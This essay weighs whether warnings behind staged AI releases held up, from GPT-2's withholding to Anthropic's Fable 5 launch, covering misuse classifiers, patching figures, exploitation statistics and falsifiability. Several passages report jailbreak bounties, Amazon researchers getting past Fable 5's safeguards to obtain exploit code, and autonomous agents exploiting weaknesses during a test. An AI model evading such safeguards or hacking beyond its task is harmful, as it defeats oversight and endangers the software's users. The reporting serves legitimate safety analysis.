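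The copies of GPT-2 are still a weak control group, because they came out after six months of publicity and cannot show what an unannounced release in February would have done. OpenGPT-2 appeared two days after OpenAI's own 774-million-parameter model, and according to Gokaslan, Google's staff had asked the students to publish it quietly. If spammers did use it, their text would have been as hard to trace as text written with GPT-2.

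Withholding also led some developers to hold back their own models and encouraged others to build them. Hugging Face decided not to publish a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia had kept back Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity. The Grover team and the Brown students built their own models partly because they could not get adequate access to GPT-2, and Leahy was attracted by the mystery around it.

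Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspects that there would have been fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it outright. He is probably right, but this is a weaker objection to withholding than it seems, because fewer copies would not have protected anyone if the original had been available to everyone in February. The rush to replicate the model did, however, shorten the delay that withholding could achieve.

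### What people could reasonably expect in February 2019

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, wrote the open letter in The Gradient that asked OpenAI to publish. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Governments have to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them protects nobody, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew it was possible, but after thirty years of Photoshop everybody knows. Zhang expected the public to become just as sceptical of machine-written text.

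He also thought GPT-2's samples were too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. In OpenAI's showpiece story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had named a release date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed out that people can distrust pictures and still communicate, because they mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, but that distrusting words does far more harm. His main fear was astroturfing, or faking popular support. Someone had sent American regulators a flood of fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality. Those comments were detected because their format was nearly identical, but GPT-2 could make each one different.

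Zelikman did not think withholding GPT-2 would work for long. He expected somebody to put an equivalent model online within a few months, and the governments and companies with the most to gain could build their own. He supported the decision anyway because it let researchers and lawmakers practise on a case where mistakes would not matter much.

Howard calculated that training such a model in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 with the inevitable mistakes, and that nobody was likely to manage it for at least a couple of months. He valued the time OpenAI had gained by withholding the model. Computer security researchers who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details, and he did not want AI researchers to adopt a lower standard. But a state trying to swing an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people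 defending against it could not. Howard was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, but he said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

The forecasts about copying were good. A comparable model took six months to appear, and Leahy estimated that the computing he used was worth about $43,000. Zhang was right that society would cope, but the Cornell study undermines one of his reasons, because readers were willing to overlook the sort of mistake he thought made the text unusable.

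These writers also disagreed less than "release" and "don't release" suggest. Zhang could accept a short delay, and Zelikman wrote that he would probably have favoured a fixed delay if he had thought lawmakers and researchers would use the time. A delay of a few months was therefore reasonable given what people knew then, and OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism by announcing an end date.

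### The case that the warning was early

Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, and his review is the most authoritative statement of the view that the warning was right but premature. He reviewed the malicious uses listed in the original announcement and concluded that "everything we listed here happened", though mostly with much better systems released far later. OpenAI had expected significant harm soon. By 2024 Clark thought the harm had been further away and, so far, less serious, saying that "the internet still has integrity".

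Clark's comparison of AI forecasts to financial trading was about timing, but he thinks forecasters also have a poor record on the scale and severity of harm, even when they correctly predict what people will eventually do with a technology. A developer needs estimates of timing, scale and severity to apply the cost-loss formula.

Clark also explains that he and his colleagues made the mistake by asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when few organisations had OpenAI's skills. The disruptive uses arrived after companies built interfaces that anyone could operate, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI had partly worked this out by November 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, wrote that unskilled people would become a substantial threat once somebody offered an easy way to produce text in bulk. They said they could not predict when that would happen. OpenAI made this forecast,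 which was better than the one in February, after months of watching people fail to do much with the model, so it is a modest example of a developer learning while it waits.

The lessons OpenAI published in 2022 complicate the claim that the warning named the right dangers. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse of GPT-3 it found was much more varied, including role-play of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial showed that these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk, which is close to what Zelikman had feared in 2019.

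OpenAI's 2019 list did include spam, which covers advertising for dubious medical products, but OpenAI misjudged how common spam would be compared with propaganda. Clark says the most disruptive use of language models by 2024 was probably the mass production of low-grade content for money. He does not count this among the malicious uses OpenAI identified, since much of it is an ordinary business response to the way websites earn money.

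Criminals have since found uses less like those on the list. The Anthropic misuse report that Maier cited in 2026 described attackers using AI to rebuild malware as soon as security software recognised it. That is a serious harm from language models, but OpenAI's announcement was about deceptive and abusive text. Counting malware as confirmation of the 2019 warning would reduce the warning to a prediction that people would eventually do something bad with AI, which hardly anyone disputed.

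### Whether later harm can vindicate the warning

A warning without a deadline becomes more likely to come true the longer people wait. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody uses a language model for a major deception campaign. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, but the chance that it happens within nine months is only about 15%. Someone who warned of such a campaign in 2019 without giving a date could very probably say by 2029 that the warning had come true, even though a nine-month delay would most likely have passed without a campaign.

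Later harm does support part of what OpenAI said. It shows that machine-written text could cause harm in the way OpenAI described, which counts against critics who thought such text would never be worth worrying about. It also supports OpenAI's decision to consider future models as well as GPT-2. Clark recalls that the team had seen performance improve steadily with size, so when they looked at GPT-2 they were also thinking about the larger models to come.

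But the same history counts against a warning about GPT-2 in particular. If misuse became widespread only once models were much better and anyone could operate them, then GPT-2 lacked what abusers needed. A meteorologist who evacuates a town a month before a storm arrives has the timing wrong, even if he was right that the region gets storms.

The remaining defence is that early precaution can be useful practice. OpenAI staff had this in mind from the start. One senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, and that researchers would not be ready when it mattered unless they began changing their publishing habits while it seemed "like a big joke". Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar argument to persuade Leahy not to publish his copy. He said the direct effects of releasing it would probably not be very bad, but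 OpenAI's staged release could help make caution normal among AI researchers before they built much more powerful systems.

This is a good reason for a trial run, and the response from companies such as AI21 suggests that the trial had some effect. But most of the public heard a different reason. A developer that withholds a model mainly to establish a custom should say so, because people who believe they have heard an urgent warning will judge it by whether the danger appears. Clark now thinks OpenAI also owed its audience more evidence. OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news, but it had run no experiment to support its claim about impersonating people online.

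He also doubts that stricter control would have achieved much. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most about $100,000 in 2019 and at most about $500 in 2024. If the cost fell at a constant percentage rate, it dropped by a little over half during the nine months of staged release. A short delay can therefore keep such a model from people with small budgets for a while, but no developer acting alone could have kept it from them until the more serious misuse began.

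### Which charges the record supports

If "wrong" simply means that the forecast event did not occur, the answer depends on which forecast people have in mind. Nobody has publicly traced large-scale deception to GPT-2, and a very large campaign is unlikely to have escaped notice for years. Anyone who expected the model itself to do great damage was mistaken. OpenAI's announcement was about what people might do with such systems in general, and people later did those things. OpenAI deserves little credit for that forecast, because it gave no date or scale that could have shown it to be mistaken.

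The evidence that OpenAI overestimated the probability of harm is stronger than it was in 2019, mainly because Clark says that the team considered the harm imminent and did too few experiments to justify its claims. The second admission matters more because it concerns what OpenAI knew at the time, not how things turned out. The evidence still falls short of proof, since without a numerical estimate from February 2019, nobody can say how far OpenAI's estimate exceeded the evidence it had. Even a low probability of harm could have justified a delay that had few drawbacks.

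It is still unclear whether the delay did more good than harm. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's later tests contradict his claim about detection. The most accurate detector used RoBERTa, a different kind of language model that was already public, and it beat detectors built on GPT-2 models of similar size. OpenAI had also published a large set of GPT-2's output in May so that outsiders could train detectors without the model. Researchers who wanted to study other aspects of the full model did lose months of work, and no one has estimated the value of that work.

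Of the charges against the decision, the record comes closest to confirming that withholding made no difference, at least to misuse. The decision kept a model of this quality from the public for six months. People then had OpenGPT-2, CTRL and finally GPT-2 itself, and there is no sign that they did serious damage with any of them. Abusers would therefore probably have done little harm with GPT-2 if they had had it in the spring of 2019. The main uncertainty is whether the months of publicity had made readers and platforms more careful, which nobody measured.

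## How uneventful the release of Mythos-class models has been

The years after 2019 are evidence about GPT-2 itself, but Anthropic has never put Mythos Preview on general sale. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, switched it off three days later under a government order, and restored it on 1 July. By 5 December, Fable 5 had been continuously available to the public for a little over five months. Those months are evidence mainly about Fable 5 and its safeguards.

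### What the public received

A set of classifiers, AI systems that look for signs of misuse, separates Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

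With the classifiers running, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Nobody tried to get around the classifiers in those tests, but other testers did, looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks at once. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty programme without finding one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short session, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch people before they use them on a large scale.

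If the safeguards work, quiet months are very weak evidence about the model Anthropic withheld. By the earlier figures, a dangerous model has about a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in five months. Suppose the safeguards prevent nine in ten such incidents, which cuts the chance to 2%, and investigators have a 1% chance of wrongly blaming a harmless model. Five quiet months would then lower the estimated probability that the unrestricted model is dangerous from 30% to 29.8%. The quiet months are better evidence against an immediate collapse of the safeguards, which would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

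### Three weeks offline

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department had used national security export controls, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

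The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

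On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

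Despite the suspension, the release still counts as uneventful in the sense used here, because nobody has reported an attack that used the Amazon technique. But outsiders did get past one part of the safeguards within three days. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests while it was trying to get a product back on sale, but it also said that Commerce Department testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

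Anthropic's defence resembles the argument its critics made in April, when they pointed out that cheap models could find a flaw the company had advertised. Both arguments are sound for simple flaws, but neither shows that a cheap model can do everything Mythos 5 does. Anthropic can therefore call the Amazon findings ordinary and Mythos 5 dangerous without contradicting itself, but it cannot also treat every flaw a Mythos-class model finds as evidence of unusual danger.

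The episode also tested an advantage of hosted access, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone on the day it received the order.

### What the delay produced

How much harm the delay could prevent (r in the cost-loss formula) depends largely on how many flaws defenders repaired in time. Project Glasswing has produced many figures on these repairs.

Anthropic said that by 22 May it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. It withheld most of the details to protect people still running the faulty software, which makes the total hard to check. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 after earlier tests with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox users had those repairs before Fable 5 went on sale.

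Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and published running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May totals for reports and repairs. Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

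| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent reports much faster than maintainers repaired the flaws, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these may not be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them that way. Others may already have been repaired, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce.

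The best-validated figure comes from security firms that Anthropic engaged to review its findings. By November they had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. A real flaw can still be trivial, out of an attacker's reach or already known to the maintainer. In the May sample, reviewers examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity and confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical.

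Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, has followed the project closely and is more critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in September, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic's headline totals therefore overstate the danger, although they still include hundreds of patched flaws after these corrections.

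Few open-source patches were known when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low count in May, including that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down. It also reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to those companies fixing their own code. Even so, the difference suggests that a shortage of people to fix flaws held defenders back more than a shortage of discoveries, and a few more weeks of restricted access would not have solved that.

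The delay also gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, having doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to the company's increased confidence in its guardrails. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch. That gives outsiders a reason to examine the tests closely, and the Institute's partial success is the least favourable result Anthropic published.

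If the classifiers keep working, they were probably a more valuable result of the delay than the patches. They can keep most attackers from using the model's hacking skills while maintainers work through a backlog they could not clear in nine weeks.

### Similar models from other companies

The copies of GPT-2 gave some idea of what people would have done with the original. A similar comparison for Mythos Preview needs a model about as good at hacking that was released with weaker restrictions.

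Some critics reject the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true." If he is right, people had equally good tools for finding flaws throughout the spring, and withholding Mythos Preview kept little from them.

The test results that Anthropic cites favour its own model. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a tester can run an attack with many steps. This is a better test of an attacker's tool than a list of flaws, because the model has to find a way in and then keep going. But success in a simulation does not show that the model would beat a well-defended company whose staff notice the intruder halfway through. In its own tests of attacks on websites, the security company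 XBOW also found the model to be a significant step up.

This disagreement is partly about what to measure. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that, in one test, a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Schneier's objection is a good answer to headlines about the number of flaws, but it does not address the skill that worried Anthropic most.

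GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, both available by June 2026, matched Fable 5 on the simple flaws in the Amazon report. This does not show that they equal Mythos 5, which Anthropic said that month had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model. But they help test the weaker claim that making flaws easy to find is dangerous in itself. If it were, attacks should have surged as such models spread, and the figures for the first half of 2026 show an increase but no surge.

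OpenAI's next models are perhaps a closer comparison in ability, but OpenAI restricted access to them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The wider release came in July. OpenAI also reserved unrestricted versions of its models with strong hacking skills for vetted researchers, companies and governments. A quiet period after a restricted release by OpenAI cannot show what an unrestricted release by Anthropic would have done.

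Open-weight models would make the best comparison because nobody can restrict who uses them. But they are also the hardest to learn from, since victims seldom find out which model an attacker used. Open models also improve quickly, so what people did with the models available in June is poor evidence about those available in the autumn.

### What the attack figures cover

Several companies and agencies count the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reports 215, 34% more than a year earlier. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reports 239, compared with 82 on the official list of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The counts differ by up to a factor of six because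 the trackers watch different systems and accept different evidence, so only changes within one tracker's figures mean much.

All of these figures stop at the end of June. The public had Fable 5 for only three days of that half-year, so the figures provide a baseline for judging its release but very little evidence of its effects. They do cover the weeks after the April announcement, when Anthropic's partners were finding thousands of flaws and reporting many of them.

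The number of newly catalogued flaws in that period was 45% higher than in the previous half-year, according to Garrity's figures. But attackers used only about 200 of them within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Recorded Future's explanation is that an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a reliable attack that is worth the effort, and most flaws can't be turned into one.

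Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. Of 126 catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, attackers had used one, in the publishing software Ghost. At the general rate they would have used about two, so a single case is no sign that the flaws Anthropic finds are unusually dangerous or that Glasswing protected people unusually well.

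The Ghost flaw could still allow a comparison like the one Italy allowed for the year-2000 bug, because some sites will have installed the patch and others won't have. Garrity's company saw attacks on vulnerable machines it runs to detect them, but he does not compare patched sites with unpatched ones.

Figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws are easier to misuse. In November 2026 the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth told a large audience that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically strike a week before a repair exists. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the same estimate, but it is based on the company's investigations in 2025, so Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, cannot have caused the fall. The decline also began much earlier, from an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers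 are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Other measures produce very different results. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's list was five days in 2025, down from 8.5. For the first half of 2026, Recorded Future found a median of 31 days between disclosure and exploitation. The average was 564 days because attackers still use some very old flaws. Garrity's median fell from 120 days to 80, but the share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Most of the evidence points to faster attacks, but the acceleration began long before any Mythos-class model existed.

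### The November outages

Four large American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) gives the dates from Perlroth's list. Microsoft's services failed on the 12th, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide on the 13th. Major banks had trouble on the 16th, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network on the 17th. Since April, commentators had predicted an attack on everything, and to a frightened public the failures looked like that attack.

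Officials denied that a cyberattack had caused the failures. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, claimed "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack." *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief* (Matthews, 2026) reports that President Trump told Americans to relax and called the failures "individual events." Microsoft blamed a technical defect, JPMorgan Chase blamed software bugs, and the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance. The cause of the FAA's failure was still unclear on 18 November.

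The Washington Sun then reported a more specific explanation from three anonymous sources, who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that patching had caused the outages. AI models had reportedly found so many weaknesses that engineers were installing more patches at once than the systems could handle. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages in a statement to Forlini (2026, *A failure of implementation*).

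Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from a little-known fact-checking site, rated the Sun's account misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations. The rating is too harsh on the Sun's claims about the banks and the NSA. Installing patches is a kind of maintenance, and a faulty patch is a software bug, so the public and private statements could both be true. Crosscheck is more convincing when it says it is unproven that one new kind of risk caused the whole series. The Sun's sources were anonymous, and Warner's team mentioned only the NSA and the banks.

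Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, raises another possibility, that outages were no more common than usual but fear of AI made journalists report more of them. Counting outages of similar size in earlier years would test this. A nationwide halt to flights is rare, with only three this century by Thompson's count, but it is the failure with the least evidence of a connection to AI.

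The evidence linking the failures to Mythos is weaker than the evidence linking them to patches in general. Bank of America, one of the banks affected, had disclosed in October, before its systems failed, that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws exposed by Mythos. That makes a connection plausible, but the bank did not say that one of those repairs caused the failure, and engineers install patches for many other reasons.

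If rushed patches did cause some of the outages, the damage was a side effect of defence, so in the cost-loss formula it belongs in C, the cost of the precaution, rather than L, the loss from attacks. Critics could fairly count it against the April alarm. Anthropic's defenders could reply that the flaws were real and that other models would soon have exposed them anyway, perhaps to attackers first. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the work to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which annoys drivers but is better than letting it collapse. His comparison works for serious flaws that attackers were likely to use, but it is less persuasive for the many that maintainers rated as minor, where a slower, better-tested repair might have been safer.

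### Which harms fit the April warning

Anthropic warned in April that people would use skills like those of Mythos Preview to make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive. There is good evidence that criminals use AI to break into computers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. It classed 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. But the period ended in March 2026, before anyone outside the group Anthropic had chosen could use a Mythos-class model. The harm was already growing, so a further rise after June would not by itself show that Fable 5 was responsible.

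Later reports support the same conclusion but are harder to connect with any model. Thompson mentions a November FBI advisory that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI to attack organisations around the world. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that criminals were buying more AI tools on the dark web. Buyers may not know which model such a tool runs on, and victims almost never do. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that lawmakers raised the breach of a Treasury system with bank regulators. A breach is the kind of harm at issue, but this one cannot confirm or refute a warning about Mythos without a public link to a particular model.

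Investigators can sometimes identify the model. Recorded Future describes PromptSpy, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini to interpret what is on the phone's screen so that it can stay installed. This is a confirmed case of malware benefiting from a named model, though the benefit was modest and the case had nothing to do with Anthropic's release. Recorded Future found that most criminals in the first half of the year were using AI in this way, to improve old methods.

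AI systems also carried out attacks during tests. Recorded Future cites a July incident at Hugging Face in which autonomous agents found weaknesses and exploited them with limited human help. It links to OpenAI's account of the incident. In December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies over such hacks. These cases support Anthropic's claim about what advanced models can do, but they don't fit its account of how the harm would arise, because no criminal had obtained the model. Restricting public access, as Anthropic did in April, would not have prevented an accident inside a developer's own test.

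The outages were disruptive, and some may have been connected to AI, but Anthropic had warned of attacks. The outages therefore do not match the warning unless the official denials are false.

People who already distrusted the warning find support in this record. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI on exploitation has been "real but modest" and that companies have overhyped it. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security experts similarly argue that established controls can manage most of the risk. Garrity's figures are the stronger part of this case because they show that a surge in newly found flaws did not immediately lead to a surge in attacks. However, they end too soon to show that the release of Fable 5 was harmless.

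Perlroth describes the same months as "just the opening chapter." She expects attackers to catch up while defenders are still struggling to patch their systems. Kaiser also thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because AI is better at finding flaws than at helping to fix them. She expects defenders to overtake them eventually. Anthropic's own figures show a growing backlog, which supports this worry. But a prediction that the worst is still to come can't be tested unless it includes a date.

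Nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to Fable 5 by early December 2026, so its release has been uneventful so far. Anthropic has logs that outside trackers lack. It could use them to repeat its study of banned accounts for the period since 1 July, and report how many attackers got past the classifiers and what they did next. That could help outsiders tell whether the safeguards stopped serious attackers or whether few had tried.

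## The charge that these defences can never fail

Anthropic's defenders can say that the months since July have been quiet because Fable 5's safeguards worked. OpenAI's defenders have no such safeguards to credit, so they say the warning about GPT-2 was early, as Clark does, or that waiting was reasonable given what people knew, as Brundage does. Any of these explanations may be true, but a critic can fairly object that together they cover every possible outcome.

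| What happens after the warning | What a defender can say | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | The warning was right | None so far |
| Quiet after a release with safeguards | The safeguards worked | Fable 5 |
| Quiet after a release without safeguards | The warning was early, or waiting was still a reasonable gamble | GPT-2 |

No outcome in the table counts against the developer. Defenders can also wait to see what happens before they choose an explanation, and they can cite harm caused by models other than the developer's own. If criminals used another company's model to shut down a hospital next year, many people would say Anthropic had been right in April. A developer that cannot be proved wrong risks nothing by issuing a warning, and if warnings bring publicity, it has a reason to keep issuing them.

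The charge applies only to someone who would use all of these explanations. Brundage and Clark make different claims, and either claim could be wrong.

### Popper and Lakatos on excuses

Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, described meeting the same problem in Vienna in 1919. He told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case easily and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold.

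Popper also imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, so neither act was evidence for his theory. Einstein had taken a risk by predicting that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found them in their usual positions in 1919, the result would have counted strongly against his theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. He accused astrologers of a "soothsayer's trick", predicting things so vaguely that the predictions could hardly fail.

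The defence that "the warning was early" has the same fault if nobody gives a date for the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the statement "unicorns exist". Finding a unicorn would prove it, but failing to find one in a particular place would not refute it. The claim that language models will some day do serious harm is similar, because a single disaster could confirm it but no number of quiet years could refute it.

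Popper allowed scientists to explain away a failed prediction if other people could test the explanation. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's laws seemed to require, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. By contrast, Popper thought Marxists blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying which of their actions had saved it or what should happen next.

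"The safeguards worked" could be either kind of explanation. If Anthropic's defenders predicted what the company's logs of blocked attackers contain before outsiders saw them, they would be following the astronomers' example. If their only evidence is that the release was uneventful, they are doing what Popper accused the Marxists of doing.

Imre Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction, so he judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* says a programme has a "hard core" of ideas its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions they adjust when predictions fail. In Lakatos (1970), *Science as Successful Prediction*, a programme is progressive if each revision predicts something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating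 if not. For example, astronomers used Newton's theory to predict when and where Halley's comet would return, whereas Marxists explained the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague only afterwards.

The hard core of the case for withholding is that increasingly capable models will let people do serious harm. The protective belt includes assumptions about which model, which people and when. OpenAI revised those assumptions in November 2019, when it predicted that easier tools would make unskilled people a threat. This new prediction roughly came true, so the revision was modestly progressive. The claim in 2024 that the original warning had been early made no new prediction.

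It is harder to give Anthropic credit for its April forecast that similar skills would soon spread, even though other models soon matched Fable 5 on some simple tasks. Lakatos gave credit only for predictions that competing theories would not also make. Newport and Marcus thought Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of its rivals, so they would also have expected the rivals to catch up. Unlike these critics, Anthropic expects much more frequent and destructive attacks if such skills spread without safeguards, but the release of Fable 5 did not test that prediction.

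### A rule, a probability and a cause

The best reply to the charge is that the table mixes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different kind of criticism.

"Withhold a model when the expected harm exceeds the cost of withholding it" is a rule of choice. It predicts nothing, so no event can refute it, just as arriving safely does not refute the advice to wear a seat belt. Popper thought that unfalsifiable statements could be meaningful. Critics can still argue against the rule, for instance by showing that it leaves out an important cost. They can also accept the rule but show that a developer misapplied it because the probability of harm was below the cost-loss threshold.

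People can test a claim about probability, such as "the chance of serious harm was 10%", over many cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six, a figure anyone could check by doing the same sums.

Suppose developers warned of a 10% chance of harm from each of a series of comparable, independent releases. If the warnings were accurate, there would be an 81% chance that the first two releases were both uneventful, but less than a 5% chance that the first 29 all were. Even 29 uneventful releases would not strictly refute the forecasts, because a long run of luck is always possible. Forecasters and critics therefore have to agree in advance how unlikely a run must be for them to reject the forecasts.

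One quiet release should still lower the estimated danger slightly. In the earlier example, a quiet year lowered it from 30% to 21%, while an incident would have raised it to about 90%. Weighted by their probabilities, these possible changes must average to zero, so someone who would become more worried after an incident must become at least a little less worried after a quiet year. Defenders can call the quiet year weak evidence against the danger, but they cannot say it was no evidence if they would have treated an incident as confirmation.

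"Our caution prevented harm" is a causal claim, so it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the caution. Because of the preparedness paradox, people can easily misread an uneventful release as showing either that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary.

The defence that waiting was still a reasonable gamble is the only one that applies a rule for making decisions, so it is the only one that can legitimately hold whatever the outcome. Critics can still question whether the odds looked as bad at the time as the developer now says.

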